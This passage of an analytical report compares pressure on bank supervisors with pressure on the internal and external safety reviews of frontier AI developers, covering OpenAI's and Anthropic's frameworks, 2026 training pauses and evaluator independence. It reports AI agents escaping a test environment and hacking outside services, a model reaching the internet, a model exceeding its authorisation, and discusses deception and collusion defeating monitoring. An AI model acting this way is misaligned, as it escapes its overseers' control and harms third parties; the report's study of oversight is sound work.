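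Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) attributed the problem to misdirected attention. According to the testimony, examiners had become something like management consultants and needed to concentrate on the core financial risks that can destroy a bank. Tougher supervision would not help much if everyone was focused on the wrong risks.

Resources also mattered, as scheduled hours for supervising the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The reviewers admitted that it is hard to tell from one failure how much each cause contributed.

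### Bowman's review and its findings so far

Michelle Bowman, who now holds Quarles's old post, had wanted an outside review since 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as hurried, limited and conducted by internal staff. In March 2026 Bowman announced that an external firm would conduct a new review, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). The firm, Starling, had produced two interim reviews by the end of November 2026, but no final report had appeared by 1 December.

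Bowman presented the first findings in London on 18 September. Supervisors knew, or should have known, about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 and did not act promptly. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reported that Starling attributed this to unclear authority and a long-standing culture of risk aversion. Starling rejected two explanations from 2023: looser rules after a 2018 law and directives from the former vice chair. Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reported that staff believed doing nothing was safer than risking a wrong decision.

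This describes another pressure, although it sounds like a rejection of the pressure explanation. If examiners get into trouble for wrongly criticising a bank but not for staying silent, an unfavourable finding is riskier for them than a favourable one. The two reviews mainly disagree about where the pressure came from. In 2023 the reviewers put much of it down to recent policy, while Starling thinks it was in the institution all along.

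Some older evidence supports Starling. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes a review after the 2008 financial crisis that found "excessive risk aversion and deference from supervisors". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a separate regulator that Quarles did not run, also concluded that it could have acted sooner on Signature Bank. But the FDIC was only partly insulated from the same pressure, since it also had a Trump-appointed head until early 2022. A later policy could also have made an old habit of caution worse.

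The second interim review shifted the emphasis to how responsibility was divided. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Bowman's testimony, published on 30 November, that the review found staff took substantial action, but that this did not resolve the bank's weaknesses because responsibility was divided between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Three of the four people who had held or performed the vice chair's job described its authority as executive, and one described it as shared. The division between Washington and the Reserve Banks could itself put pressure on regional supervisors. The Federal Reserve explained in 2023 that the Board staff who agree a bank's rating with a Reserve Bank also help to evaluate that Reserve Bank. A regional supervisor therefore has a reason not to insist when the two disagree.

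Almost everyone who has explained the failure had a stake in the answer. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, had succeeded Quarles and was criticising his predecessor's policy. Critics on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) told Bowman that she had voted for the deregulation that earlier reviews blamed, and feared that her review would shift the blame elsewhere. The Federal Reserve also chose and pays Starling. These stakes don't make the findings wrong. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the first interim review mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews. Its different conclusion therefore comes more from interpretation than from new evidence. Publishing the interview notes, with names removed, would let others check whether staff blamed Quarles's policy or an older habit.

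### Hindsight in accident inquiries

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was easy to foresee. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups different endings, and asked them to judge how likely each outcome had been. People gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had heard.

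An investigator who reads the files of a failed bank has the same difficulty, because the warning about deposits stands out from the other thirty findings. In March 2022 nobody knew how far interest rates would rise or that customers would withdraw $40 billion in a day. The phrase "knew, or should have known" also combines two different failures. If supervisors knew, they had the evidence and did not use it, which makes pressure or deference a more likely explanation, but if they only should have known, their methods may have been at fault.

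Documents written before the disaster offer some protection against hindsight, because their writers did not know the outcome. Comparisons with similar organisations also help. For example, the 31 open findings are more informative because similar banks had about a third as many.

### The reviews that nobody investigates

Because inquiries follow disasters, they mostly miss the reviews that stopped an unsafe design. In the earlier invented example, about 130 of every 1,000 unsafe designs get past four review layers under pressure, and the other 870 meet at least one objection. If all 130 cause accidents, investigators will study only those. They will find that every reviewer gave in each time and may conclude that the pressure is irresistible, even though each reviewer objected to 40 percent of the unsafe designs they reviewed.

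Studying only disasters can also make pressure look harmful when it isn't. Suppose 90 percent of projects have a tight deadline and deadlines have no effect on reviewers. About 90 percent of the disasters will still have happened under a tight deadline, and each report will describe it in detail. To learn anything about the effect, investigators also need to know how common tight deadlines were among the projects that went well.

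This is especially hard in banking because supervisors' ratings are confidential. If an examiner forced a bank to sell risky bonds in 2021 and the bank survived, the public would probably never hear about it.

A better sample starts with organisations in trouble, before anyone knows which will fail. The New Republic's *The Truth About Banking Regulation* describes a study like this, in which Congress's auditors examined 72 savings and loan institutions that regulators knew were in difficulty in the 1980s. Regulators gave about half of them only a warning, and in 70 percent of those cases the problems went uncorrected. A warning may have been enough in the other 30 percent, which no inquiry into a collapsed bank could have shown.

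## Competitive pressure on the internal safety reviews of AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use their own staff for much of their safety review, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's auditors and supervisors worked for other organisations. A developer may lose customers, investors and researchers if a rival releases a better model first, so everyone who could delay a release has some reason not to.

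### Who controls each layer

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether a new model could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. The framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of these capabilities. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders judges the results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

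| Layer at OpenAI | Who appoints or adopts it | Who can overrule it | What a delay could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testers | Company managers | The advisory group, which interprets their results | The goodwill of colleagues whose launch has to wait |
| Written framework | Senior management, on the group's advice | Senior management, by changing it | A rule that often delays launches may not survive the next revision |
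| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate | Reappointment after a one-year term |
| Senior management | The board | The board's safety committee | Revenue, investment and the company's lead |
| Board | Its existing directors | Nobody inside the company | The support of staff and investors |

The last column is an inference from each layer's position. The chief executive also controls the money for carrying out the framework and can decide without the advisers. Like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, the advisers can give advice but cannot "filibuster". The board's committee can reverse a decision, but it gets much of its information from the managers it oversees.

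Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Afterwards, they normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

Giving one or two people the final decision makes it clear who is responsible, which was unclear among Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. But pressure on those people then affects the budgets and careers of everyone below them.

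### Faster releases and shorter tests

Shortly before OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who used to have months to examine a model now had days. The Decoder also mentioned reports of much shorter safety reviews since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. Human experts carry out slower "deep dives" to check the automated results. However, if a model stays below the warning level in the automated tests, the advisory group can decide that no further work is necessary. The automated tests therefore often determine whether a deep dive takes place. This may be sensible if the tests are good, and a shorter review is not necessarily more lenient.

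Testing more often can make a review worse. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

Fast progress also makes test results go out of date, even when no test is cut short. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish. If a study takes six months and the company releases a model every three months, the results apply to a model two generations old.

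### The clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm, because people could use the rival's system instead. Before reducing them, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the decision. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

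OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the clause, gave the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

The reasoning makes sense for one company, but safeguards could weaken across the industry if every company adopted it. Suppose three developers have such a clause, and their safeguards stop 99, 97 and 95 percent of misuse attempts. A fourth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60 percent. If each of the three decides that the extra risk is small, all of them could drop to 61 percent. Reviewers at three companies would then approve much weaker safeguards while following their rules exactly. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but the people who judge whether OpenAI has met it also stand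 to lose from a delay.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment.

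Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

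Uncertain test results are a reason for clearer thresholds or more caution, and Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases. But uncertainty doesn't justify making a pause depend on what competitors do. By the company's own account, then, competition helped to change the rule. This written account is unusually good evidence, because investigators of the earlier cases had to infer pressure from timing and testimony.

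However, the old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an insider, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

The current policy also changes what happens when information is missing. Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic had to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met, so uncertainty about competitors can remove the obligation to pause. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

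The 2026 policy added some protections. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This brings in extra reviewers when competition is most likely to distort the decision, and the trust's members have less to lose from a delay than the managers do. How well this works depends largely on who decides whether the argument about rivals played a large enough part to require their approval.

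### The board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, which on paper made it unusually independent for a corporate board.

Within three days, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

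The dispute was probably not mainly about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because the board needed information it could trust in order to oversee safety.

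The employees had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many may have signed out of loyalty, or because the board had explained so little. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone stay. The employees' threat to leave was credible because another company was ready to hire them all, so competition for researchers limited what the board could do.

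### Who acted first in the pauses of 2026

In 2026 leading developers delayed training or releases several times, even though their rivals were close behind. This is evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns, though it is stronger evidence if the companies' own reviews prompted the delays than if an incident forced them.

| Step | What preceded it | Did an internal review act first? |
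|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | Its AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and a new model looked dangerously good at hacking | Partly |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments, announced 31 August | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Probably not |
| Meta delayed a Muse model, reported in September | Safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive | Unclear |
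| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | No, but OpenAI's own monitoring caught it |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | The model performed badly in internal safety tests | Yes, according to press reports |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, announced 30 November | No incident, according to its chief executive | Yes, by the company's account |

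#### OpenAI's pauses

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed computing environment. They hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's pause to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

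The evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own assessment, so an internal review contributed. But OpenAI had stopped its riskiest work immediately after the incident. Until then, its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. Cost may have been one reason, since the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, but OpenAI did not say so.

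Astra also tested the written framework, which required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August the company let some work on Astra continue under stricter security rules and kept a significant number of other tasks paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, and the company began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The framework worked as intended if the new rules were strict enough, but OpenAI wrote those rules and judged Astra against them itself while it had a valuable product waiting to be released.

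The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a configuration error in September let another model reach the internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI again acted after an incident, but this time its own monitoring caught the problem early.

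GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of an internal review acting before any reported harm. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company was holding the model back. The earlier incidents, though, probably made OpenAI's testers more alert and a delay easier to defend.

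#### Meta's and Anthropic's delays

Less is known about Meta's decision to delay. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. It is unclear from his remark whether safety staff asked for the delay or he chose it himself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest training delay in an essay. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of training from November to January and was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest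 frontier model to address security* that he could extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice. Mathur notes that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, so it had new investors to worry about. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price rose on the news. Little can be inferred about investors' reasons from one day's trading, but they evidently did not punish the company for waiting.

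#### Why the pauses are limited evidence

Senior management at OpenAI and Anthropic announced or defended all of these delays. The delays are good evidence that leaders will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they do not show whether an advisory group could stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

The incentives had also changed since July. After its agents attacked other companies, OpenAI risked investigations and blame if it carried on as before, so its reviewers had less to lose by objecting. Several developers slowed down within a few months of each other, so each lost less ground to competitors by delaying.

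The companies still consider caution a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI has called for shared safety thresholds so that careful developers do not suffer commercially, and acknowledged that it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments and control the pace of development. Leading companies may benefit from rules that slow their rivals, but these requests also make sense if a company that is careful alone falls behind.

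### Cheap safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Competition can also affect which protections a company builds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making AI systems behave as people intend. It uses "safety tax" to mean what a developer gives up to make a system safe, often some performance. The higher the tax, the more tempting it is to go without the protection. OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring is an example of a safety tax.

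Three of the techniques are cheap because they fit companies' existing training methods. Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer. AI feedback replaces some or all of those people with another AI that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor's judgments to train a more capable model.

The other four work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing its own goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and the results help train a stronger AI.

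Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. One is that developers are unwilling to pay the safety tax. The others are:

- very high or suddenly increasing ability;
- deception, where a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour;
- collusion between AI systems;
- spreading misbehaviour, where training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general;
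- tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- poor generalisation, where good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Unpaid tax | Ability | Deception | Collusion | Spreading misbehaviour | Hard judging | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
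| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheap training techniques share five weaknesses. A company that chose its protections by price could therefore use all three and still have no good defence against some failures, such as a model that learned early to deceive. Even an honest safety committee might count the techniques as three protections when together they provide little more than one.

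Representation engineering complicates this conclusion, because Dung and Mai also describe it as inexpensive, and it has only two of the five weaknesses. The only weakness it shares with debate is poor generalisation. Pressure to save money favours protections that fail together, but a company that looks for the overlap can avoid some of it cheaply. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue the expensive techniques, since they do not face the same competition.

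Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table is based on arguments rather than experiments, and "yes" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Some entries are also debatable. For instance, the table doesn't list deception or collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, although they write elsewhere that it may be prone to both.

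They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which may have different weaknesses because they do not depend on training a model to behave well. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and closed computing environments during training for this reason. But it expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Collusion between AI systems could then defeat several protections that now fail for different reasons.

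## Competitive and political pressure on outside reviewers of AI

External evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They do not work for the developer's chief executive, but most need its permission to examine its models, and they need it early. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, pointed out that outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

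A developer can grant that access, limit it or withdraw it, so it has power over a reviewer even if it pays them nothing.

| Outside layer | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication | Can it stop a release? | Whose displeasure could cost it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testers, such as Accenture | The developer | The developer | The developer has a large say | No | The developer's |
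| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Donors, though developers may supply free use of models | The developer | The evaluator, within limits agreed with the developer | No | The developer's |
| Government testing institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, under voluntary agreements | Depends on the agreement | Not under those agreements | The developer's and the government's |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not settled | The developer | Not settled | No | The developer's |
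| Regulators with legal powers, such as the European Commission | Taxpayers | The law | The regulator | Yes | The government's |

### What each outside layer could lose

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work, although it said when it announced the choice that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could also lose other business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen had a similar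 conflict when it sold consulting services to Enron while auditing its accounts.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, depends less on developers for money. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It took no payment from Anthropic for a long assessment that autumn, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could still lose its access to the models it evaluates.

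An evaluator's reputation protects the public less than an auditor's should, because there are so few frontier AI developers. For the audit firm with 200 equally valuable clients, a 1 in 200 chance of exposure was enough to make hiding a fault not worth the risk. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By the same calculation, an evaluator that works with only those four would need to face a 1 in 4 chance of exposure. The threshold is probably lower for a non-profit, because it might lose donors too.

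Government institutes have public money, but they depend on developers for access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, and it gave CAISI early access to one of its products. Both institutes could lose access if they annoyed OpenAI. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so its leaders answer to President Trump, who wants American companies to move quickly. The UK institute answers to British ministers, so Trump has no direct authority over it.

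### Anthropic's pledge and the right to publish

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI also called for "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

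The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were better for METR. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the top tier. Middle-tier evaluators get less access but can also publish without approval. Bottom-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

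SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from pleasing Anthropic while it decides how critical to be. Anthropic's explanation is that new evaluators still have to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. That is a fair reason to check a first report for mistakes, but the company could do so without the power to block it.

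### Why developers want to control access

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to a few experts and let them publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can give misleading results, which rules out most ordinary auditors.

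Evaluators who work with several developers could also carry one developer's secrets to another. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR mainly for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a method that makes training twice as fast is valuable to a competitor, but an evaluator also needs to know about it to judge how soon the next model will arrive. If the developer decides what is confidential, its commercial interests can influence what the public learns about the risk.

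Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank cannot remove its examiners, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were still slow to act, so legal authority does not guarantee a tough review.

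### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

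In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the evaluators credible choices but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI cannot demand redactions simply because they are unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

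OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The station quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

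Employees can tell an outsider where to look, so pressure on them also weakens outside review. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with external evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But staff who believe Balesni have a reason to keep quiet even if he is mistaken.

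### Conflicts of interest that the evaluators' own standard misses

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Its checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the question leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and job offers. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". METR disclosed the talks elsewhere. Bak-Coleman compares the standard with that of the journal PNAS, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

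AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but does not bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned the offer down. An investment from Anthropic might make an evaluator harsher on OpenAI, while the hope of a sale to OpenAI would make it more lenient.

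Social ties are harder to disclose on a form. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Few people know enough to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them learned their skills at the companies that train these models. The FAA had the same problem with aircraft engineers. Barring reviewers who have worked at AI companies would remove some conflicts of interest, but also some of the most capable reviewers.

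Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations clearly captured. His examples show that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but he does not identify a finding that anyone softened for those reasons.

### Evidence for and against biased findings

In Gujarat, engineers repeated the pollution measurements made by paid auditors, and researchers used the new readings to show that the auditors were biased. There seems to be no similar check on AI evaluators, so for now the evidence is about their incentives and what developers withhold.

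The best evidence against a strong bias comes from METR's work on Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published the results on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

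On the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a judgment that would be unwelcome to any developer about to sell shares.

METR, which had access to the private version of an Anthropic report, also exposed that the public version was more reassuring. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers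 from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

One unwelcome report does not prove that METR felt no pressure. METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question, and nobody knows what it would have written if it had had no future access to protect. Readers cannot easily check for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions and to state its main conclusions.

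Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is about safety and may well be correct, but the redactions still require the public to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's decision about what to hide.

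### The White House accord and the case for speed

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It does not specify who pays the auditors, what they can see or whom they report to.

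The accord adds several layers of oversight on paper, but the company designs the controls and chooses the auditor, and its own directors sit on the committee. If a rival is about to release a better model, the same commercial pressure could affect every layer.

Political pressure can also make reviews stronger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. A company may not want to embarrass the president by ignoring an accord it signed in front of him. That incentive lasts only as long as he cares about the accord, and he has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

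The administration showed its preference for speed in an executive order on 2 June. A draft had proposed giving the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. In the signed version, the government asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant cited by PPC Land said Trump had delayed signing the stricter version after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the final order an important step.

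According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order aims to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. It also aims to protect government and private computer systems against attack. Capable models can help with that, so delaying one harms security as well as business. The administration also regards leadership in AI as a matter of national security and fears that long reviews would help foreign competitors.

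The change from 90 days to 30 is evidence that industry can influence the time available for a government review, but not that government testers have reported fewer dangers as a result. The government could still do useful tests in 30 days, though not a six-month laboratory trial. Some external evaluators have had less than a week with a model before its release, and others have had no time at all.

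### Rules with legal force

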